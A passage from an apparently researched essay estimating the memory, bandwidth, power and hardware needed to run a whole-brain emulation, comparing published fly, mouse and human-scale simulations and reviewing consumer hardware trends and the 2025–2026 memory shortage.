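Most neurons connect mainly to others nearby, so a synapse's address can be shorter if it only has to distinguish between neurons in that neighbourhood. Picking one of N equally likely items takes log2(N) bits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano assumes that a neuron's short-distance connections can reach about 10 million neighbours. Picking one of 10 million takes 24 bits instead of 37, which would reduce the minimum from about 500 terabytes to 360.

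The order of a neuron's synapses in its list doesn't matter, so the program can sort them by address and store only the gaps between consecutive addresses. For k targets among N possible ones, the best such code takes about log2(N/k) + 1.4 bits per synapse. With 1,200 targets among 10 million neighbours, that is about 15 bits. Adding 5 bits for the strength makes about 20 bits per synapse, which reduces the mind's memory to about 250 terabytes, as much as 3,000 H100s hold.

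Long-distance connections still need longer addresses, but if a neuron sends many of them to one distant region, a program could store the region's address once and then use short addresses within it. Further savings depend on how predictable the wiring is. *A Phenomenological Theory of Spatially Structured Local Synaptic Connectivity* gives a formula for the expected number of contacts between two neurons, based on the shapes of their branches and their relative positions. A program could use such a formula to give likely connections shorter codes than unlikely ones, while still recording the wiring exactly.

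An emulation could not simply replace a person's actual wiring with the likely wiring. Brains grow new synapses as well as adjusting old ones, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats the choice of which neurons to connect as a way of storing information, separate from the strength of the synapse. The departures from the expected pattern may therefore hold some of the person's memories. For the same reason, software that regenerates random connections from a formula instead of storing them is of little use for emulating a particular person.

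Even if the addresses took no space, storing 5 bits of strength for each of 10^14 synapses would need about 60 terabytes, or the memory of 800 H100s. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* uses one byte per synapse, also without addresses, and gets 100 terabytes, over 1,000 times the memory of a chip with roughly the brain's processing power.

| What the computer holds | Memory | H100s needed to hold it |
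|---|---|---|
| Strengths only | 60 terabytes | 800 |
| Strengths and compressed local addresses | 250 terabytes | 3,000 |
| Strengths and full addresses | 500 terabytes | 6,000 |
| Compact wiring record from Nowinski | 0.4–3.9 petabytes | 5,000–48,000 |
| Mouse allowance from Zanichelli and colleagues, scaled up | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | 16,000–32,000 |
| Running state with learning, from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | 3–5 petabytes | 38,000–63,000 |
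| Spiking network from Sandberg and Bostrom | 8 petabytes | 100,000 |

### Reading the synapses fast enough

The computer must also move this data between memory and processor. When a neuron fires, an event-driven program looks up its outgoing synapses. For each one, it reads the synapse's record and adds its strength to a running total for the receiving neuron. The record takes about 5 bytes, and reading and rewriting the total takes a few more, so each spike through a synapse moves about 10 bytes. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second therefore implies 10^14 to 10^16 bytes a second.

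An H100 can read about 3.4 × 10^12 bytes a second from its fast memory, so this traffic would take the full bandwidth of 30 to 3,000 chips. In theory, 6,000 chips would be more than enough. With 10^14 synapses and one spike per neuron per second, the mind would use about 5% of their combined bandwidth.

In practice, much of that margin can disappear, because a chip reaches its rated bandwidth only when it reads long runs of neighbouring data. Memory delivers data in blocks, typically of 32 bytes or more on a GPU, and has to open a row of cells before reading from that row. A program that reads 4 bytes from one place and 4 from another fetches a whole block each time and often has to wait for a new row to open.

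Spikes cause this kind of access because the neurons that receive a signal can be anywhere in memory. If the program has to fetch one block for the synapse's record, then read and rewrite another for the running total, each event moves nearly 100 bytes instead of 10. At one spike a second, that takes about half of the rated bandwidth, not counting any time lost opening rows. Learning adds scattered reads, because the records of a neuron's incoming synapses are spread across the lists of a thousand or more other neurons.

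A time-based simulation avoids some of the scattered reads by going through every synapse in order, but it must move a lot of data. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second if the program updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. That is the full rated bandwidth of about 8 million H100s, although the post gives 400,000 to 1 million.

Measurements support the concern about bandwidth. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, who found that memory bandwidth and delays in the links between chips were the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron model they studied. These bottlenecks were worst in large networks whose neurons receive many inputs.

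In the Open Philanthropy discussions, Christiano estimates a much lower figure for the brain's own communication by counting each spike once, when a neuron sends it. One spike a second, timed to the nearest millisecond, carries about 10 bits, which gives around 10^11 bytes a second over short distances and 10^9 across the whole brain. An older Nvidia chip, the V100, can read about 10^12 bytes a second. But a conventional computer also has to fetch each synapse's strength from memory, while the brain stores it at the synapse, where the spike arrives. His figure is best read as a minimum, and a computer with separate memory and processors will have to move many times more data.

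The traffic between chips depends on where the program puts each neuron. If it scatters neurons at random across 6,000 chips, the 1,200 or so synapses from one neuron end up on about 1,000 different chips, and every spike has to reach all of them. If each neuron spikes once a second and each message takes 5 bytes, the total traffic is about 4.5 × 10^14 bytes a second. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation* (Andregg, 2023) puts networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second, so the network would cost around $36 million.

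Keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip would greatly reduce traffic between chips, because most local spikes could stay on one chip or travel to a few others. Each of the 6,000 chips would hold about 14 million neurons, more than the 10 million that Christiano places within short reach of any one neuron.

### Running a mind slowly

These bandwidth figures are for a mind running in real time. At a hundredth of that speed, the mind needs a hundredth of the bandwidth and processing, but still 500 terabytes of memory. The body and surroundings can slow by the same factor, so the mind need not notice any difference.

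How much an operator saves by slowing an emulation down depends on where the operator keeps its data. If storing the data costs M a year and processing at real-time speed costs C, running at s times that speed costs M + sC. Halving the speed nearly halves the total when processing is most of the cost, but saves very little when storage is most of it. Hanson used this reasoning to conclude that the slowest emulations would run at about the speed where the two costs are equal.

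*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports that Hanson calculated the speed of the slowest minds from estimates of the brain's memory and processing that AI Impacts gathered for this purpose. The result was between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. A mind running at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

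Such extreme speeds make economic sense only if storage is very cheap compared with processing. With H100s, storage costs much more than processing, because the mind needs thousands of chips for memory and perhaps only one for arithmetic. Slowing the mind down saves almost nothing until the operator moves its data to cheaper storage.

Twenty solid-state drives of 25 terabytes each could hold the minimum mind and fit in a single server. Each drive can read about 10^10 bytes a second, so together they could read 2 × 10^11. A mind with 10^14 synapses must read 10^14 to 10^15 bytes for each second of experience, so it would run 500 to 5,000 times slower than real time. Drives read data in blocks of several kilobytes, which suits this use fairly well because the full list of synapses from one neuron takes about 6 kilobytes. The running totals for all the neurons would need less than 350 gigabytes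 of ordinary memory.

Speeding a mind up is much harder. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit at about five times real time for a mind on 20,000 H100s. All the chips have to finish each step, which covers 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, before any can start the next. At ten times real time, a step would have to take 10 microseconds, but the arithmetic alone takes 11. At more than 100 times real time, sending one message between chips and getting a reply would take up the whole step, no matter how many chips were added.

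A mind running 500 times slower than real time could not hold a conversation with an ordinary person, since a one-minute reply would take over eight hours. It could exchange letters, but not control a machine, respond to an emergency or keep up with colleagues. It would take 114 years to do the work of one 2,000-hour working year.

Running an emulation slowly therefore removes most of the profit from a stolen worker. The slowness would matter less to a patient person who wanted to hold someone captive, or to keep a dead relative in some sense alive. At 500 to 5,000 times slower than real time, a captive would experience between 2 and 18 hours per calendar year.

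## What brain simulations run so far have required

Researchers have simulated whole brains, or networks as large as whole brains, on machines ranging from one thread of an ordinary processor to some of the world's largest supercomputers. The hardware and running times of these simulations help check estimates based on counts of synapses and spikes. The simulations vary widely in how much biological detail they include, and only the smallest follow a wiring diagram traced from an actual brain.

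### A fly brain on one processor thread

As of 2025, the adult fruit fly had the largest brain with a complete connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The FlyWire project made the map from electron microscope images, using software to trace the neurons and people to correct the traces. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a working model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

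Every neuron in the model is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses join the two neurons, and its sign depends on whether the sending neuron probably excites or inhibits others. Nearly all the other numbers come from earlier experiments. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one, which sets how far a single synapse moves the receiving neuron's voltage.

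Simulating one second of fly brain activity takes about five minutes on one processor thread, or 300 times as long as real time. A laptop can run several threads, and the brain's 50 million synapses fit in half a gigabyte even at 10 bytes each. Apart from the roundworm's 302 neurons, the fly brain is the only complete one that people can currently run on a laptop from its actual wiring.

*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier fly model with only 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. Its builders had to predict the connections from the shapes of the neurons. By October 2026, *FPGAFly* had reported fitting a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

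Shiu and colleagues tested their model more thoroughly than anyone has tested a larger one. In the simulation, they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar and checked which other neurons responded, including a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for proboscis extension. The model predicted that 11 types would cause it, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types that the model predicted would not cause extension also did.

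Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. That figure drops to 84% without the 106 activation tests, most of which the model could get right by predicting that nothing would happen. Better evidence for the model is that its results depend on the wiring. Stimulating the sugar neurons always activated the motor neuron when the model used the real connection strengths, but did so in only one of 100 networks with randomly shuffled strengths.

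Simulated neurons fire only when something stimulates them, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect, and the model failed on some cell types that probably work by inhibition. It also missed a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. They tested the model on feeding and grooming, but didn't test for anything the mapped fly had learned.

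### Eon Systems' fly with a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Futurism reported that Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a system that joins the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published model of a fly's body that has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. When the virtual fly touches sugar or dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, passes the activity of a few neurons to the body, and then runs the body for 15 milliseconds.

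A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and Eon's program reads only a handful of them. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each of those affects speed or turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate a walking fly, then compute the leg movements. A published model of the fly's visual system also feeds into the simulated brain, though Eon calls its contribution somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects the simulated fly's behavior.

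Critics objected mainly to the controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that can already balance and walk can turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and whether the simulated brain has the activity patterns that a real fly uses to track its heading.

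Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team tested the point about controllers by connecting a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. The experiment doesn't reproduce Eon's system, because Eon set its translation by hand, but it shows that a virtual fly body can walk convincingly when a different animal's simulated nervous system controls it.

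The critics are right that the video is poor evidence for an emulation. The evidence that the brain model resembles a fly's brain comes from the tests published in 2024, and the body adds little to it. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Whether simulating the brain alone counts as emulation depends on the definition. Zanichelli and colleagues require, at minimum, nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, neurons modeled in at least as much detail as point neurons, activity on the timescale of spikes, and different cell types. The fly model meets most of these requirements, but it uses identical units for all its neurons. Shiu helped write the definition and holds equity in Eon, so he has an interest in what counts as an emulation.

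### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips save much of the time and energy needed to fetch synapses from separate memory. They divide the work among many small cores, each with its own memory for a group of neurons and their synapses. The cores send one another spikes, so they communicate little when few neurons fire. Such a chip should therefore suit a brain simulation well, provided each core can hold its neurons' synapses in memory.

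Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the fly brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. They first merged the synapses between each pair of neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections without changing how the simple neurons behave. They also rounded the connection strengths and capped the largest ones. They checked the result by repeating the sugar experiment and comparing the firing rates with those from conventional software. The chips ran the simulation orders of magnitude faster than the conventional software did, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active.

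Fitting the connections into memory was harder than running them. Most fly neurons have a modest number of connections, but the busiest one receives more than 10,000, and a core with a small memory can't easily hold that many. Older chips had stricter limits. IBM's TrueNorth had a million neurons on a chip but allowed each only 256 inputs.

Intel's Hala Point, which is about the size of a microwave oven, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel rates it at 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, with a maximum power of 2,600 watts. By that rating, one chip holds about 110 million synapses, roughly seven times as many as the merged fly connectome has, yet Wang and colleagues needed 12 chips to run it. Rated capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much real wiring a chip can hold, though some of the gap may come from how they divided the network, and later software might pack it better.

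### A detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku

The fly runs use the simplest common neuron model. In November 2025, Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented a far more detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. The simulation ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, each roughly a separate computer. The full-scale run took up to 32 seconds for each second of simulated time. Arkhipov said models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

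Even this model leaves out some biology that might increase the computing power an emulation needs. The project's page on Neulite, the simulator that runs the neurons, lists a "perisomatic" neuron model. Such models put active ion channels around the cell body and treat the dendrites as passive cables, so they miss much of the complex processing dendrites may do. Arkhipov added that the model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only crude sensory input.

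Running the same detailed model in real time would take 32 times the computing power of Fugaku, which can perform about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would need more than 10^23 FLOP/s, over ten times the 2008 roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, even though the roadmap assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron. Programs seldom use a supercomputer's full capacity, which probably explains part of the difference, and better software could use more of that capacity.

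The mouse cortex simulation doesn't fill Fugaku's memory. Arkhipov thinks the machine could hold a macaque brain with 6 billion neurons, almost 700 times as many as the mouse simulation. If the running time grew in proportion, one simulated second would take about six hours. A detailed model on existing hardware can therefore be very large or fairly fast, but not both, and a model the size of a macaque brain would be far too slow to hold a conversation.

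He said that a model that runs on a supercomputer need not be complete or correct, and that making one biologically realistic would take much more experimental data. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) lists the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions as the sources of the existing data. These databases describe the mouse cortex in general and don't give the synapses of any particular mouse.

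### Networks the size of a human brain

Simulations that approach the size of a human brain use simple model neurons. In 2013, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and its partners announced a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. The machine needed 82,944 processors and about 40 minutes to simulate one second of the network's activity. The researchers connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test the software and the machine.

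A later RIKEN project on Fugaku simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses in a model of the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes the project under a heading that mentions 86 billion neurons, about twice as many as the run included. The model's activity at rest included beta and gamma waves, which electrodes also record from living brains. When the team increased the network size and the number of nodes together, the running time hardly changed, so communication between nodes was not yet a serious obstacle for this model.

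In the largest run by neuron count, published in 2024, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the run covered about five minutes of simulated time at 1/120 of real speed, which would take about ten hours. Each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The network had roughly 50 trillion synapses in total, half the low estimate for a human.

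The simulation's wiring came from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. An MRI scan can show roughly which brain regions connect to each other, but each point in it covers about a million times the volume of a single cell, so the builders had to guess how the individual neurons connect. The model's overall activity was a good match for brain scans of a person at rest.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a review from August 2026, describes spiking models of an entire hemisphere as computationally tractable, but hard to fit to a particular subject because of the computation and many assumptions they require.

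### Synapses per device

The table gives the number of synapses per device in each run. A device is a processor thread, a chip, a GPU or a supercomputer node, so the rows compare quite different hardware. The power figures for the supercomputers are what they draw on a standard benchmark, roughly 13 megawatts for K and 30 megawatts for Fugaku. The figures for Loihi 2 use Hala Point's maximum power. The row for the 45-billion-neuron model assumes that it used all of Fugaku.

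| Run | Synapses | Devices | Times slower than real time | Synapses per device | Synapses per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, Shiu and colleagues | 50 million | 1 processor thread | 300 | 50 million | unknown |
| Fly, Wang and colleagues | 50 million before merging | 12 Loihi 2 chips | varies with activity | 4 million | 2 million |
| Hala Point, rated capacity only | 128 billion | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | no run | 110 million | 50 million |
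| Detailed mouse cortex | 26 billion | 158,976 Fugaku nodes | 32 | 160,000 | 900 |
| Random network on K | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | 125 million | 800,000 |
| Human-scale model on Fugaku | 35 trillion | 158,976 nodes | unknown | 220 million | 1.2 million |
| Human-scale model at Fudan | 50 trillion | 14,000 GPUs | 120 | 3.7 billion | unknown |

The widest gap between simulations comes from how detailed their neurons are. Fugaku ran over 1,000 times more synapses per node with simple neurons than with detailed ones. Most of that difference comes from computing time rather than memory, since a detailed model the size of a macaque brain would hold about 100 million synapses per node, half as many as the simple model.

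The Fudan GPUs held the most synapses each, at 3.7 billion. With the 500-terabyte minimum, an H100 would hold about 16 billion, so the Fudan figure is a little under a quarter of that. The measured figure is close enough that the minimum looks realistic for storage, particularly since many GPUs have less memory than an H100. At 3.7 billion synapses per GPU, 10^14 synapses would fill about 27,000 GPUs.

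Running those 27,000 GPUs' worth of synapses in real time would take over 3 million GPUs if adding GPUs sped up the network in proportion. The arithmetic for simple neurons needs far fewer, so much of the delay must have another cause, perhaps the links between GPUs, which Schons blames. In that case, more GPUs might not help, but faster links and better placement of the neurons would.

The low estimate for the human brain, 10^14 synapses, is two million times the fly's 50 million. If dividing the work among threads added no overhead, the software that Shiu and colleagues used could run a human-sized network on two million threads, 300 times slower than real time. Matching real time would take 600 million threads.

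This extrapolation could be too high or too low. General-purpose research software is slow, and *FPGAFly* and the Loihi 2 run suggest that far less hardware could do the same work. But even the strongest sugar stimulus made only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons fire, so the five minutes probably went mostly on updating silent neurons. A human brain at work would produce far more spikes per neuron, and its neuron addresses would be longer, at 37 bits instead of the fly's 17.

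At 5 bytes per synapse, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 60 fly brains. A human brain's 10^14 synapses, about as many as two million flies have, would fit in the memory of roughly 31,000 such laptops. The hardware gap between running a fly on a laptop and running a person is therefore smaller than the ratio of synapses suggests, but it is still more than four orders of magnitude in memory alone.

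Someone trying to hide an emulated mind would care about power as well as size. At its rated capacity, Hala Point holds about 50 million synapses per watt, so 10^14 synapses would take nearly 800 of the machines and 2 megawatts, about half the power of 6,000 H100s. At the density that Wang and colleagues reached with the fly's actual wiring, the same number of synapses would need about 24 million chips and over 50 megawatts. Brain-inspired chips may become easier to hide than GPUs, but the fly simulation is no evidence that they already are.

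### Generic wiring and particular minds

No human-scale run used a person's connectome, because none exists. Even for mice, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of brain has about 120,000 neurons, just over 1% of the number in the cortex model.

Generic wiring is a reasonable substitute for a particular person's when the aim is to measure a machine, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on whose synapses are simulated. These runs show that existing computers can store and update tens of trillions of synapses between simple neurons, but not that such a network would think.

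Using invented wiring in place of a real brain's probably makes the hardware look somewhat more capable than it is. Builders can choose regular wiring that suits their machine, and Wang and colleagues note that the largest models still rely on this. Real brains have some neurons with unusually many connections, which made the fly brain awkward to fit on Loihi 2. On the other hand, most of these programs were research code running on whatever hardware their developers could get, and nobody designed them to run one mind on as little hardware as possible.

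The biological checks on the large simulations are much weaker than those on the fly simulation. Beta and gamma waves come from the combined activity of many neurons, and networks with quite different wiring can produce them. Brain scans average over even larger groups of neurons. A simulation could match both the waves and the scans without containing any of the memories that distinguish one person from another.

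The Carboncopies Foundation argues that validating an emulation requires comparing its internal activity with that of the original brain, including when the animal isn't performing a task. For an upload, it also asks whether the model carries an individual's memories or synaptic strengths. Researchers can begin to make the first comparison in flies. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test is a simple example, since it shows that the model's behaviour depends on the particular connections they gave it. A similar test on a human-scale network would only compare one set of guessed connections with another.

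## How fast consumer hardware improves, and its physical limits

Holding one mind takes about 31,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory each. That number falls as laptops improve, but their memory, bandwidth and processing improve at very different rates. Over the past ten years, consumer machines have gained far more processing than memory, and in 2026 a shortage made memory several times more expensive. A laptop also has to run on a few dozen watts, because it can't get rid of much more heat than that.

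### Ten years of laptops and graphics cards

The table compares Apple's 15-inch MacBook Pro from late 2016 with the 16-inch M5 Max model from 2026. The newer machine's specifications come from Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*, and its launch price comes from Tom's Guide's *New MacBook Pro M5 Pro and M5 Max announced*. That price is for a configuration with much less than 128 GB of memory.

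| | MacBook Pro, 2016 | MacBook Pro, 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum memory | 16 GB | 128 GB | 25% |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 614 GB/s | 36% |
| Maximum storage | 2 TB | 8 TB | 16% |
| Power adapter | 87 W | 140 W | 5% |
| Starting price | $2,399 | $2,699 | 1% |

One mind would fill about 4,000 of the newer laptops. The growth rates are probably too high, though, because some heavier workstation laptops already held 64 GB in 2016, and part of the gain in bandwidth will be hard to repeat. A factor of four in the 18-fold increase came from Apple making the path between memory and processor four times as wide.

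Apple publishes no FLOP/s figure for the M5 Max, so processing speed is easier to compare on desktop computers, where the graphics card does most of the arithmetic. Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) put Nvidia's Titan X, a top consumer card of 2015, at 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 250 watts. Nvidia's top consumer card in 2026, the RTX 5090, has 21,760 cores running at up to 2.41 billion cycles a second (NVIDIA, *GeForce RTX 5090*). Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the card peaks at 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* gives its bandwidth, power and launch price.

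| | Titan X, 2015 | RTX 5090, 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit processing | 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 33% |
| Memory | 12 GB | 32 GB | 11% |
| Memory bandwidth | 336 GB/s | 1,790 GB/s | 19% |
| Power | 250 W | 575 W | 9% |
| Launch price | $999 | $1,999 | 7% |
| Processing per watt | 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 23% |
| Processing per dollar | 6.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s | 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 24% |

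The newer card does 17 times as much arithmetic but draws 2.3 times as much power. Laptops can't draw much more power than they do now, so the sevenfold gain per watt is a better guide to how much they can improve.

Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second for the RTX 5090, 32 times its figure for 32-bit arithmetic. The larger figure is for low-precision matrix arithmetic, which is of little use to a brain simulation.

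### Published trends

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that every two years over two decades, the peak processing speed of server chips tripled, memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of the links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the 20 years, processing speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives a slower rate for processing, 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic (Rahman, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that memory capacity doubles about every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by 40% a year (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). The table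 gives all of these rates as yearly growth.

| | Server chips, Gholami and colleagues | AI chips, Epoch AI | Titan X to RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 73% | 36% | 33% |
| Memory capacity | 41% | 19% | 11% |
| Memory bandwidth | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| Links between chips | 18% | no figure | no figure |
| Processing per watt | no figure | 40% | 23% |
| Processing per dollar | no figure | 49% | 24% |

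The high processing rate in the first column probably comes largely from lower precision. Gholami and colleagues say switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone raised the processing capability of AI chips more than tenfold. Designers can't repeat that switch many times, because there are only so many bits to remove. The 36% rate holds precision fixed and agrees well with the figures for the two graphics cards, so it is the better rate to use for brain emulation.

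The figure for processing per dollar comes from Epoch AI's data on sales of AI chips since 2023, with a likely range of 36% to 66% a year. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then processing per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times as much per dollar. Consumer graphics cards gained only about eightfold per dollar in roughly the same time. This suggests that data-centre trends overstate what a private buyer gets, though the comparison isn't exact because Epoch AI adjusts for inflation and counts each chip's matrix units.

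### The memory wall

Processors have improved faster than memory for so long that many programs now spend most of their time waiting for data. William Wulf and Sally McKee called this problem the memory wall in 1995. Suppose a program finds 80% of its data in the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor, and has to fetch the other 20% from main memory. On average, it needs one fetch for every five operations. If a fetch takes longer than five processor cycles, the fetches alone determine how fast the program runs, and a faster processor doesn't help.

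How much slow memory delays a program depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it reads from memory. Gholami and colleagues ran two language models of about the same size, BERT and GPT-2, on an Intel processor. BERT processes a whole text at once and uses each number it fetches many times. GPT-2 produces text one piece at a time and has to read its stored numbers again for each piece. GPT-2 took much longer, even though the two models did about the same number of operations.

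A brain simulation can have a lower intensity than either. Each spike through a synapse moves about 10 bytes and may need only one addition, or a tenth of an operation per byte. An RTX 5090 can do 59 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so the simulation would use less than 0.2% of the card's processing power. Even at 100 operations per spike, the top of Carlsmith's range, the processors would be idle most of the time while the card read data from memory. An RTX 5090 has 17 times the processing power of a Titan X, but it would run such a simulation only about five times as fast, because memory bandwidth has grown only about fivefold.

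AI companies reduce the problem by answering many users at once, so that each number they read from memory serves a whole batch of requests, but a single hidden mind provides no batch. Caches don't help much either. They keep recently used data close to the processor, but if a neuron fires once a second, the program reads a large part of the brain's other synapses before it needs that neuron's synapses again. The RTX 5090's cache holds 96 megabytes, only 0.3% of the card's memory.

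Gholami and colleagues suggest that chip designers give up some peak processing speed for better caches and more memory, which would help a brain simulation even more than most AI systems. But the memory wall has persisted despite 30 years of attempts to overcome it. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a roadmap for the next decade of AI hardware, still calls it a "perennial challenge" and describes stacking chips in three dimensions as essential to easing it.

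### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI data centres were on course to use about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Much of their demand is for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked kind that sits beside AI chips. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that high-bandwidth memory is made from the same silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM and sells for roughly 30% more, so manufacturers have moved production towards it, leaving less memory for personal computers.

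The laptop maker Schenker reported that laptop memory prices rose sixfold in 12 months (Morales, 2026, *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*). Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier, that Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, and that the prices of some desktops with a lot of memory rose by about 70%. The RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999, sold for at least $4,920 by late 2026. At that price, the card costs about $154 per gigabyte of graphics memory, compared with $83 for the Titan X in 2015.

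The memory in a typical new laptop has shrunk. Manufacturers had settled on 16 GB as the usual minimum by 2024, but Engadget's *RAM prices are crazy high, but do not settle for an 8GB laptop* describes new Dell and Apple models that start at 8 GB, as many laptops did in 2019. Dell charges $200 for another 8 GB. At that price, the 500 terabytes for one mind would cost $12.5 million.

Memory producers expect the shortage to last for years. Micron predicts much tighter supply in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and Samsung expects deficits through 2028 (The Tribune, *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*). SK Hynix, the second-largest producer, thinks the shortage could continue through 2030. Long-term contracts already cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

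These companies benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Acer's chief executive thinks prices could level off in 2027 as cheap Chinese memory arrives. Experts quoted in the South Korean press expect a flood of new supply in 2029. Ganglani adds that SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak, as investors worried that AI spending would slow.

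The memory industry has a long history of shortages followed by gluts, and it is building new factories that should start production in 2028. If demand from AI fell after that, those factories would make cheap memory for everyone else. The shortage is therefore good evidence that memory in ordinary laptops will grow slowly for the next few years, but weak evidence about the decades after that.

### The energy cost of moving data

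Reading a number from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energy use in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5. Reading one byte from DRAM therefore takes more energy than 250 16-bit operations.

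For a mind with 10^14 synapses and one spike per neuron per second, the simplest arithmetic would take only about 15 watts. Moving 10 bytes each time a spike crosses a synapse would take 400 picojoules, which adds up to 40 kilowatts for the whole brain. If the reads are scattered, so that each crossing moves nearly 100 bytes, the total approaches 400 kilowatts.

Storing the mind in DRAM uses power too, even when nothing reads it. DRAM holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every bit about 16 times a second. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to store a bit at 0.01 picojoules. If each rewrite uses the same energy, keeping 500 terabytes in DRAM takes roughly 600 watts. Flash memory, used in solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power but wears out with repeated writing, which would be a problem for a mind that keeps learning.

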